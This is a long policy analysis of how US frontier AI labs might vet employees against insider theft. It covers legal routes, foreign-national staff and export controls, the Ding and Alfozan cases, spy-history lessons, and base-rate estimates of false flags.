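The best case for a lawful check today is probably a small DHS pilot limited to the terrorist watchlist. It could rely on the 2003 directive's provision for private-sector screening and on each person's written consent. Government lawyers might not accept this, and the pilot would search the database least likely to contain someone who wants to steal a model. For anything more useful, Congress would have to pass a law that does the following:

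- It names the responsible agency and defines which jobs at which companies the screening covers.
- It authorises a fingerprint check of FBI criminal records and a search of visa and travel records.
- It directs the FBI and the intelligence agencies to search their counterintelligence files, and sets a standard for failing someone. The rules for pathogen laboratories offer one, since they cover anyone reasonably suspected of being an agent of a foreign power.
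- It specifies what the agency tells the lab, and when the FBI may delay or withhold a result to protect an investigation.
- It limits how long the agency keeps people's details, and gives those it wrongly flags a way to correct the mistake.

Congress would also have to decide whether labs must take part. A voluntary scheme would be easier to pass, but a lab that relied heavily on researchers with foreign ties might stay out, and a spy could apply there. Making the screening compulsory for the few hundred people at each lab with the most sensitive access would close that gap at little cost. The law should also have no expiry date, or a distant one, because the chemical plants lost their screening when Congress failed to renew a statute, even though nobody had decided that the screening didn't work.

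## What happens to employees who are not US citizens?

Most foreigners can't hold a US security clearance, and a large share of America's AI talent comes from abroad. CSET identified 217 leading AI researchers in the United States from papers published between 2010 and 2021. As of September 2022, 70% of them were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14.

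This figure is a poor guide to frontier labs, because about 74% of those researchers held university positions while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired. Data from conference papers are more current. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those who worked at US institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. By 2022, the Chinese share had reached 38%, just above the American share of 37%, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*.

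Labs don't publish such figures for their own staff, but some partial evidence is available. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports, citing a company memo, that all 11 researchers Meta named for its new Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants and that seven were born in China.

None of this shows how many lab employees are foreign nationals today, since someone with a first degree from Beijing may have been a US citizen for ten years. Legal treatment mostly depends on a person's current status, and the categories vary from law to law.

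### Which checks are open to whom?

| | US citizen | Permanent resident | Temporary visa holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Eligible | Not eligible, apart from rare limited access | Not eligible, apart from rare limited access |
| Tailored investigation | Eligible | Possibly eligible | Possibly eligible, though recent arrivals have fewer US records |
| Database screening | Eligible | The proposal sets no citizenship rule | The proposal sets no citizenship rule |
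| Export-control law | Not a foreign person | Not a foreign person | Foreign person, so the lab may need a licence to share controlled technology |

For security clearances, the government treats permanent residents much like other foreigners. Export-control law treats them as Americans, along with protected refugees and asylees, according to the *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. A lab can therefore show a permanent resident source code that it would need a licence to show a colleague on a work visa, but the government ordinarily won't clear the permanent resident to read a Secret report about who is trying to steal that code.

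Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device, is a Saudi citizen and a US permanent resident, according to Mint. Export rules on foreign staff would not have prevented the alleged act, because they don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

Most permanent residents can apply for citizenship after five years, so for some the problem is temporary. It lasts longer for Chinese and Indian researchers, who often wait years for permanent residence because US law caps the share of employment-based green cards that can go to people born in any one country.

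### Limited access authorisation

Non-citizens have one narrow route to classified information. President Clinton's 1995 order on clearances lets an agency with compelling reasons grant limited access to a foreign employee who has special expertise. The access covers one specified project or contract, and the employee may see only information that the government could release to their own country. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. The agency's head or a designated senior official can make exceptions.

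The government can give a contractor's non-citizen employee access to classified information through a limited access authorisation, which isn't a clearance and never extends to Top Secret information. The company has to show that it urgently needs the person's unusual skills and that no suitable US citizen is readily available.

A British researcher who had spent 12 years in California might qualify to work on a classified project, but a Chinese researcher with the same history almost certainly wouldn't, because the United States releases virtually no classified information to China. Neither could use the exception to work on a commercial model, since the weights aren't classified.

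### Deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) explain that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a lab would need a licence to send the technology to that country, it needs one to show the technology to that person. Letting them use a compiled program (object code) doesn't count as an export.

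The rules go by the country where a person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer born in Shanghai who became Canadian before moving to San Francisco therefore counts as Canadian, even if she grew up in China and her family still lives there. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department uses to control weapons and military technical data, are stricter. They cover every country where someone has ever been a citizen, so she still counts as Chinese under ITAR.

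In ordinary commercial work, most of what a lab employee sees probably isn't controlled. The Biden administration put controls on some model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule. The risk is greater when staff test what an unreleased model can do. If a tester gets the model to produce detailed instructions for something on a control list, the tester may have received controlled technology.

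Labs could manage this with the technology control plans that other industries already use. According to Just Security, BIS looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. An AI lab would need to adapt the information security part. An aerospace company can log who opened a file, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in any file, so the lab would have to log the model's prompts and outputs.

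Suppose a lab is testing whether a new model can help someone make a chemical weapon, and the team includes an American, a Briton and a Chinese national on a work visa. The lab first works out which outputs might be controlled. The American can start at once. The Briton may be able to work under an exception for partner countries. For the Chinese researcher, the lab has to send BIS a licence application with her résumé and keep her away from the controlled work until BIS decides. Approval may come with conditions, such as following the plan. If the outputs might fall under ITAR, the lab should probably leave her off the project altogether, because the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals.

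She could still work on almost everything else. Just Security expects that a good plan would confine these problems to a few roles, which seems right as long as the government controls only particular outputs. If it controlled access to the model itself, she could hardly do her job.

### The "substantive contacts" test

Just Security borrows its contacts review from section 126.18 of ITAR, under which nationality alone doesn't bar someone from defence technology. The employer can either rely on a clearance from its own government or screen the employee for substantive contacts with prohibited countries, including China. These contacts include travel, business ties, keeping a home in the country, drawing a salary from there and continuing to show allegiance to it. An employee who has such contacts is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

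But a US lab can't apply this rule to its own foreign staff. The State Department wrote it for "Dual Nationals and Third-Country Nationals Employed by End-Users", as the title of its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) notice indicates. The rule might cover a British company that receives American defence technology and employs someone from India, but a lab in San Francisco with the same employee would still need a licence.

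The test is therefore useful as a model for judging people, but not as a legal shortcut. The presumption also makes the test stricter than it first sounds. A Chinese researcher who owns a flat in Nanjing and visits every spring would start out under suspicion and depend on the State Department to lift it.

### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, received on 12 June, required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled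 both models for every customer.

No employee's conduct prompted the order. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

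Lutnick's legal basis was partly a 2018 law on emerging technologies and partly a regulation meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these grounds had never before been used to control access by every foreign person, regardless of country. It also notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

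On 26 June Lutnick wrote again and allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and "Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

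Anthropic's foreign employees lost and regained access as a group. The wording Axios quotes doesn't require anyone to vet them individually. If the government had already been vetting the lab's staff, Lutnick could have exempted from the start those who had passed. Under the usual definition of a foreign person, permanent residents should have kept their access, though Anthropic's statement refers more broadly to "any foreign national".

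It could happen again. BIS undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that his agency doesn't necessarily consult the State, Defense and Energy departments before sending such a letter, as it would for a licence. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit who gets a model. A lab with many foreign researchers therefore has a reason to vet them that has little to do with spies, because it may one day need to persuade the government quickly that they should keep working.

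### Should labs exclude some nationalities?

The case for excluding non-citizens comes mostly from unnamed officials. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint reports that a number of Trump administration officials, none of them named, see employing Chinese nationals at AI companies as a national security vulnerability and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order on AI.

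Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI. She has raised concerns about foreign nationals at AI companies, and argues that an insider can do damage without stealing a model, by learning what a company is working on and who its partners are. She is right about that, but in her published remarks she doesn't specify which nationalities she would restrict or what she would restrict them from.

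In Britain, the Henry Jackson Society, a think tank, compared researchers' backgrounds with a database of Chinese universities that have military links. It found hundreds of scientists at British universities, working in fields relevant to weapons of mass destruction, whose ties would bar them from almost all postgraduate study in the United States. It didn't accuse any of them of wrongdoing. The finding is evidence that people with such ties have access to sensitive research, but it doesn't show that they pass it on.

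In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer and a Chinese national, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Other examples are weaker evidence. Metz and Tan support the fear that Chinese employees might steal secrets by citing a 2023 theft from OpenAI's internal messaging system, but a hacker committed that theft. And a ban on Chinese nationals wouldn't have affected Alfozan.

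A better argument for restrictions is that China can put pressure on its citizens in ways that no employer can see. Its 2017 intelligence law requires them to assist the state's intelligence work, and many researchers have parents in China. A lab can't tell in advance who would give in. If one person could hand over a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, it might be reasonable to exclude a thousand honest people from jobs with access to it.

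This argument is more convincing for the few people who can copy the weights than for research jobs in general. It also applies to anyone with close family in China, including US citizens, so nationality is a poor guide to who it covers.

Khawam and Schnabel's Just Security article proposes judging people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality. A researcher who regularly meets a Chinese official and hides it is a greater concern than one who only holds a Chinese passport. A foreign employee could also remove some concerns, for instance by giving up an outside job, whereas they can't easily change their nationality. However, this approach works only if someone can find out about the contacts.

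Others focus mainly on the harm of losing foreign talent. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, describes a largely zero-sum contest in which every Chinese-born researcher who comes to America is one fewer for China. Helen Toner of CSET told Metz and Tan that people see a crackdown on Chinese talent as a real threat to US companies' edge. The labs agree, though they have an interest in hiring freely. According to a report in The Information, relayed in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere.

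Researchers already in America seem harder to drive out than the talent argument implies. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere, despite six years that included visa restrictions, a pandemic and several high-profile prosecutions of Chinese researchers. However, none of the 100 had faced a ban on working with frontier models.

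A few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models now compete with American ones. Suspicion can also lead researchers to switch US labs. Yao Shunyu wrote that he left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's leaders had publicly called China a serious security threat.

The effect on new arrivals may be larger. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of top researchers working at US institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while China's rose from 11% to 28%. Much of this shift is probably because Chinese companies and universities have improved. But a talented graduate in Beijing now has a decent alternative to moving to the US, and strict US rules would make that alternative more attractive.

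### What can a government verify about a life abroad?

Nationality is the easiest thing to check because it is printed in a passport, while a person's contacts and conduct are much harder to check. This is the main practical advantage of excluding people by nationality, and perhaps why officials keep returning to it.

Two researchers from Hangzhou might apply for the same job with access to model weights, though one has lived in California for 12 years and the other arrived last autumn. The US government has 12 years of border crossings, tax records and visa applications for the longer-term resident, and investigators can interview former colleagues. It has a visa file and a few months of records for the recent arrival.

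Investigators can confirm some of the second researcher's earlier life. They can verify degrees from Chinese universities online, find past employers listed on published papers, and may find a directorship in company registers. But the Chinese state controls many of these records and could falsify them for a recruit it cared about. Investigators can't expect Chinese police to help. They also can't safely phone an old classmate, because the call might alert Chinese intelligence that the researcher is about to get a job of interest to it. When a researcher comes from a friendly country such as Britain or Canada, investigators can ask its government for help.

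Finding nothing on the first applicant means much more than finding nothing on the second. A report to the lab should therefore include how many years of the person's life investigators could check, as well as whether they found a problem. The lab could then require a minimum of perhaps five checkable years for the most sensitive access, and let the newer researcher do other work until they reach it.

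This would also apply to Americans who had lived abroad. It would still be harder on Chinese researchers than on British ones, because Chinese researchers' earlier lives are harder to check, and a lab would need legal advice on whether that amounts to indirect discrimination. But unlike a ban based on nationality, it gives people a way to qualify. The lab would also lose less talent, since it could still hire anyone and would only limit their access for a time.

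Even if an employee has a clean record after 12 years in California, their parents in Hangzhou could later be pressured, so limits on what any one employee can copy would still matter.

### How Britain screens foreign researchers

The UK already vets foreign researchers individually under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office runs it to stop sensitive knowledge reaching foreign weapons programmes. The scheme began with postgraduate students, and since 21 May 2021 it has also covered academic staff, postdoctoral researchers and visiting researchers in the relevant fields, according to the University of Manchester's *Working with staff members*. They need a certificate before they can apply for a visa.

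Whether someone has to apply depends on their nationality. Queen Mary University of London lists the exempt countries: EU and European Economic Area members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States. Everyone else needs a certificate, even if they live in an exempt country. Officials then assess the applicant's background and proposed research, so Chinese nationality triggers a check but does not determine the outcome.

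The Guardian reported in March 2023 that the Foreign Office had turned down 1,104 scientists and postgraduate students in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Some of the increase must come from more people now having to apply. Technology Times' *Scientists, Students Entry to UK Refused Amid China Crackdown* (2023) described the refusal rate as low. The figures don't measure how many of those refused would have done harm. The government won't say how many were Chinese, and in a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament it declined on national security grounds to give figures by country.

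Most applicants don't wait long. A minister said in November 2025 that officials had processed 98% of the past year's applications within 30 working days (Parallel Parliament, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, 2025). But Wendy Chamberlain, an MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, told Times Higher Education that some scholars had waited as long as six months (*‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers*). An AI lab might lose a good candidate to a competitor in that time.

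The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) suggests that a government can screen foreign researchers fairly quickly and without banning a nationality. It is less useful as a model for finding insiders. Some nationalities are exempt, so a Canadian or American working for Chinese intelligence would never face the check. The check also takes place before researchers arrive, when the government knows least about them.

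In the US version, consular officers can refer visa applicants in sensitive technical fields for a security review known as Visas Mantis, in which other agencies look for a risk of illegal technology transfer. A lab that later hires the applicant learns only that they received a visa. The reviewers were deciding whether to let a scientist into the country, possibly as a student years earlier, and may not have known that the person would later have access to model weights.

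## How often does vetting catch an insider?

Nobody knows how often vetting catches an insider, because undiscovered insiders don't appear in any count. In the two best-documented AI cases, the company's own security staff found the problem more than a year after the person was hired. They found it from activity at work, not from the person's background.

### Linwei Ding

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019. He became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He wrote software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models, so his job gave him access to the information he stole.

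NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, citing the original indictment, reports that Ding uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors said he pasted the material into Apple's Notes app and converted the notes to PDFs to avoid detection.

According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*, the engineer was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company around June 2022, while working at Google. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and late that year he applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about either company.

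Google noticed some of an employee's uploads in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first one. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, the company received an alert and an internal investigator confronted him. He said he was keeping evidence of his work and didn't plan to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had pitched his own company at an investor conference in China, and the FBI searched his home.

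In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

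Probably none of the three government options would have kept him out of Google in 2019. He wasn't a citizen, so he couldn't have held an ordinary clearance. Database screening would have flagged him only if an agency already had damaging information about him, and no published evidence suggests that one did. A tailored investigation could have covered nine years of his life in America, but the Chinese business ties that prosecutors described began about three years after Google hired him.

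Later checks would have had more evidence to find. Travel records would have shown Ding's trips to China in October 2022 and November 2023, although many innocent researchers also visit China. A repeat investigation might have worked better if it had included questions about outside jobs and a search of Chinese company registers. The Security Level 5 Task Force proposes a 13-month schedule for the most sensitive jobs. On that schedule, at least one check would have fallen in the 18 months between Ding's first known talks with the Chinese company and Google's alert.

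Even a well-timed check might have been too late, because he made his first upload slightly before those talks. An alert on large uploads to personal accounts could have caught him in May 2022, whatever his background.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan

OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 its staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors have charged him only with using, or attempting to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They haven't charged him with espionage, trade-secret theft or acting as a foreign agent. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

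The rest of the case against him is allegation. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that, according to the complaint, cameras showed him several times near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. On 5 October a camera allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. Security staff later found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Prosecutors also say that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build and hide a recorder.

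The espionage case against Alfozan has weakened, though the theft case may have strengthened. In November, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later, they said that one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. The judge released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

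If OpenAI had asked the government to vet Alfozan in July 2025, the government couldn't ordinarily have given him a clearance, because he was a permanent resident. His lawyers say he was in the process of becoming a citizen, which would have removed that obstacle. An adjudicator would then have looked at his family and contacts in Saudi Arabia.

He would probably have passed database screening. He could have failed if an agency had already connected him with foreign intelligence, but prosecutors reported no evidence of such a connection even after investigators searched his phone and computer.

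A tailored investigation would have had the most information to find. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) found him listed as a venture partner at RAED Ventures, a Riyadh investment firm. He joined at about the same time as a Saudi prince became a partner. Announcements on the firm's website mention both men, so OpenAI could have found this without government help.

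Alfozan's messages with the Saudi royal who wanted him for an AI venture would have been harder to find. According to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*, a court filing says the two were in frequent contact "throughout 2025 and 2026", which suggests they were in touch before OpenAI hired him. In May 2026, the royal asked Alfozan when he would leave OpenAI, and he replied that he would stay until his stock vested. Investigators can't normally read an applicant's WhatsApp messages, so they would have had to ask him about foreign contacts and rely on him to answer honestly.

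If he had disclosed everything, OpenAI might still reasonably have hired him, since many good engineers have foreign investors or job offers. It could have asked him to report further approaches and kept him away from work on Saudi partnerships, but neither measure would have revealed a plan to record meetings, if he had one.

### Spies who had already passed

People who spy on the US government are a better test of vetting, because many had been through a full background investigation. Katherine Herbig studied known American spies for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon research office. Her 2008 report covered 173 people since 1947, and her 2017 update covered 209. In the 2008 data, 63% of those who began spying after 1990 had a security clearance, so the government had investigated them and decided to trust them.

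The 63% figure doesn't measure how often vetting fails. People with clearances are overrepresented among spies because they have the secrets that foreign governments want, and the data leave out applicants the government turned away and spies it never caught. Known cases are also rare. The 209 average about three a year, and around four million Americans held clearances in the 2010s. Vetting may be part of the reason, but most people wouldn't spy anyway.

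A check before hiring can't find an intention to spy that doesn't exist yet. About two-thirds of the post-1990 spies Herbig studied volunteered, meaning they approached a foreign government themselves. This makes it less likely that a foreign service had planted them, but it doesn't show exactly when they decided to spy.

In 2013 the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a British government body that advised companies on security, published an analysis of more than 120 insider cases from the public and private sectors. Only 6% of the insiders had joined the organisation intending to abuse their access, while 76% thought of it themselves after starting the job. Most of the rest were recruited or exploited by someone else after being hired.

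The British cases included fraud and leaks as well as spying, so the proportions at an AI lab could be different. A foreign intelligence service has more reason to plant someone at OpenAI than at an ordinary company. But if only 6% of a lab's insiders arrived with a plan, even a perfect test for bad intentions at hiring would miss the other 94%. Real checks also look for debts, foreign ties and past dishonesty, which may indicate who would be tempted later. The study found that poor pre-employment screening was among the weaknesses at the organisations concerned.

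Money was the most common motive for spying during the Cold War, but divided loyalties have been more common since 1990. Herbig found that 80% of the post-1990 spies were not paid, so a search of their bank accounts would have found no payments for spying. About two-thirds of the post-1990 spies were born in the United States.

### What the investigators missed

Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for over 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. While earning a government salary, he bought a $540,000 house in cash. A colleague reported his new wealth in 1989, but the CIA was slow to follow up, and the FBI didn't arrest him until 1994. By then, the Soviet Union had executed at least ten of the agents he had betrayed.

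Robert Hanssen worked for the FBI for 25 years and never had to take a polygraph. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that he suspected Hanssen of spying, partly because of unexplained cash. The supervisor didn't pursue it. The FBI arrested Hanssen in 2001, but only after the US government had bought a file on him from a former Russian intelligence officer.

Better use of existing information could have stopped both men years earlier. Ana Montes's case is similar. A colleague reported her to security staff in 1996, five years before her arrest, but they dropped the matter after interviewing her.

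Edward Snowden's leak is harder to blame on a missed warning. A private contractor reinvestigated him in 2011, two years before he leaked documents about the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes. A government review later criticised the reinvestigation, partly because the investigators had learned little from anyone who knew him except his mother and girlfriend. But he said he leaked because of what he had seen at work. More interviews might or might not have led the investigators to a colleague who knew of his doubts.

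Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had a security clearance. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the FBI's claim. A panel of experts later reviewed his medical records and concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from having a clearance. The information was available to the Army, but nobody had looked for it. However, a rule that excluded everyone with a psychiatric history might discourage scientists from seeing a doctor.

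Several of the warnings in these cases came from colleagues or relatives who had seen something that wasn't in any database. An AI lab should have a named person who receives such warnings and has to record what they did about each one. Labs can set this up fairly easily, without new legislation.

### Does continuous vetting find problems sooner?

Continuous vetting almost certainly finds a problem sooner than periodic reinvestigation, if the problem leaves a record. The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years, and those with Secret clearances about every ten. If a problem was equally likely to start at any point in that period, it would have gone unnoticed for an average of two and a half years at Top Secret and five at Secret. Backlogs made the real delays longer. An automated check can find an arrest within days, and DCSA has publicised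 cases in which an alert came years before the next reinvestigation was due.

The most useful published figures come from an Army test described in a 2014 White House review. Automated checks on 3,370 soldiers, civilian staff and contractors found that 731, or 21.7%, had adverse information on record that they hadn't reported. For 99 people, about 3% of those checked, the information was serious enough for the Army to suspend or revoke their clearance.

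At the same rates, checks on the 100 people in the hypothetical lab's top tier would find about 22 with something unreported and three with a serious problem. The true figures would probably be lower, because well-paid engineers are less likely than soldiers to fall behind on their debts.

However, the serious problems mentioned in the review were things like money trouble, drug abuse and domestic abuse. These may make someone more vulnerable to recruitment, but a person who has them isn't necessarily a spy. The test shows that continuous vetting discovers what people fail to report, but not how many thefts or leaks this prevents.

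Continuous vetting can miss leaks like Jack Teixeira's. The Pentagon said it had enrolled its whole cleared workforce by October 2021. Over the next year and a half, Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, shared classified documents with people he knew online. The leaks left no trace in court or credit records. His colleagues had seen him reading intelligence he didn't need for his job, and the Air Force's inspector general found that some of them had deliberately not reported all they knew.

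Financial checks might do better against insiders who take bribes. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged With Helping Saudis Spy on Critics*, a 2019 complaint alleged that a Saudi go-between persuaded two Twitter employees to look up private details of the kingdom's critics. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, allegedly received $300,000 and a watch worth at least $20,000. A court later convicted and sentenced him to 42 months in prison. A large payment into an American bank account could have triggered an alert, but a watch or money kept abroad wouldn't have.

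### Why most flags would be false

Even an accurate check will mostly flag harmless people if malicious insiders are rare. Suppose a lab of 5,000 people has five malicious insiders, and its check catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The check would flag three malicious insiders and about 100 harmless people.

The check catches three of the five insiders. It also flags 2% of the other 4,995 people, or about 100. The lab now has a list of about 103 names, and anyone on it has about a 3% chance of being an insider.

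Passing the check is also weak evidence that an employee is not an insider. The check cuts the share of insiders by more than half, from one in 1,000 employees to about one in 2,450 among those who pass. But two insiders remain, and their managers may trust them more than before.

These inputs are invented, because nobody has measured either error rate for vetting at an AI lab. The table shows how much the result depends on them.

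| People checked | Real insiders | Insiders caught | Harmless people flagged | True flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 60% | 2% | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 90% | 2% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10% | 2% | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 60% | 0.2% | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 60% | 2% | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 60% | 2% | 0.6 | 2 | 23% |

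Catching more insiders barely improves the list of flagged people, because there are so few insiders to catch. Flagging fewer harmless people helps much more. A government agency could do this by requiring good evidence that a record belongs to the applicant, and by not treating every relative in China as a warning sign.

The row with a 10% catch rate may be the most realistic for a single check at hiring, because many insiders in the British study formed their plans after they were hired. At that rate, the lab would investigate 100 harmless people to have an even chance of finding one insider.

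The last row covers only the 100 people in the top tier, with one insider among them. This assumed rate is ten times higher than in the whole lab, because spies and thieves look for jobs with valuable access. If insiders were spread evenly across the lab, a flag in the top tier would again have only a 3% chance of being true, but the lab would have just two false flags, few enough to investigate properly.

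In 2003 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a similar calculation for polygraph screening. They imagined 10,000 employees including ten spies, the same rate of one in 1,000, and assumed the test was more accurate than the evidence justified. If examiners set the test to catch most spies, it would catch eight and wrongly flag 1,598 other employees. If examiners set it to avoid false alarms, it would wrongly flag only 39 but miss eight spies.

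| National Academies' example | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Harmless people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

The lab's check looks much better than this only because the example assumes a better check. On the Academies' assumptions, which favor the polygraph, a polygraph that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless people would catch roughly 40% of spies, rather than the example's 60%. Background checks use different evidence and might be better or worse than a polygraph. Anyone who expects vetting to catch most insiders with few false alarms is assuming that it outperforms even that polygraph.

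A flag is only the start of an inquiry, and the inquiry makes a large difference. Suppose the lab interviews all 103 people on its list, and the interviews clear 95% of the harmless ones but also wrongly clear one insider in ten. About five harmless people and an average of 2.7 insiders remain, so someone still flagged after the interview has about a 35% chance of being an insider. That is enough to justify limiting their access while the lab finds out more, but not to call them a spy.

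So the lab's response to a flag matters a great deal. Interviewing 100 harmless people might take a few weeks of staff time. Dismissing them to remove three insiders would be unfair and very expensive, and the lab would still have two insiders.

### Does vetting work by keeping insiders away?

Supporters of vetting can reasonably object that counting catches leaves out its main benefit, deterrence. Someone hiding a foreign salary may not apply for a job that requires a federal investigation, and an employee who expects a background check next year may turn down a bribe. Neither would appear in Herbig's data or in a lab's list of flags.

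Deterrence makes a check look worse. Suppose five would-be insiders are interested in the lab, and the prospect of vetting deters two of them. A check that catches 60% of would-be insiders will catch an average of 1.8 of the other three, whereas it would have caught three if all five had applied. The lab catches fewer people but is safer, because vetting has stopped 3.8 of the five rather than three.

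At least one well-known planted applicant failed to get in. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, about $70,000 to seek a US government job. He failed the Foreign Service exam twice and then applied to the CIA, where he lied about his foreign contacts during screening. He pleaded guilty in 2010 and received a four-year sentence. It isn't clear whether the CIA exposed him through its own questions or the government had learned about him in some other way. A private employer would probably have found only a young man who spoke good Chinese and had no criminal record.

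But the Chinese officers knew about the clearance process and sent him anyway. A capable intelligence service can choose recruits with clean histories or approach people after they are hired. Vetting makes both harder, which is useful, but part of its effect is to change who becomes the insider.

Deterrence should work better on amateurs. Someone planning to take a few files to a start-up has no intelligence service to coach him, and might not want to lie to a federal investigator. Ding, however, seems to have known that Google would object to what he was doing, and that didn't deter him. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his company, someone at Google scanned his badge to make it look as though he was in the office.

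The National Academies thought that polygraph tests probably deterred some people and prompted others to confess. But they attributed this to people believing the test works, whether or not it does. The same could be true of vetting, which would be a reason to announce the checks publicly but not to trust their results.

A lab could learn a little by recording how many applicants withdraw when it tells them about the vetting, and at what stage. Most of them will probably have reasons unrelated to any insider threat, such as a better offer or a dislike of government questionnaires. Each harmless researcher who withdraws is a loss, and the lab can't tell which withdrawals kept out a threat.

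### Insiders whom vetting reaches poorly

Training and better software are more useful against carelessness than a background investigation, because careless employees have no harmful intent to detect or deter.

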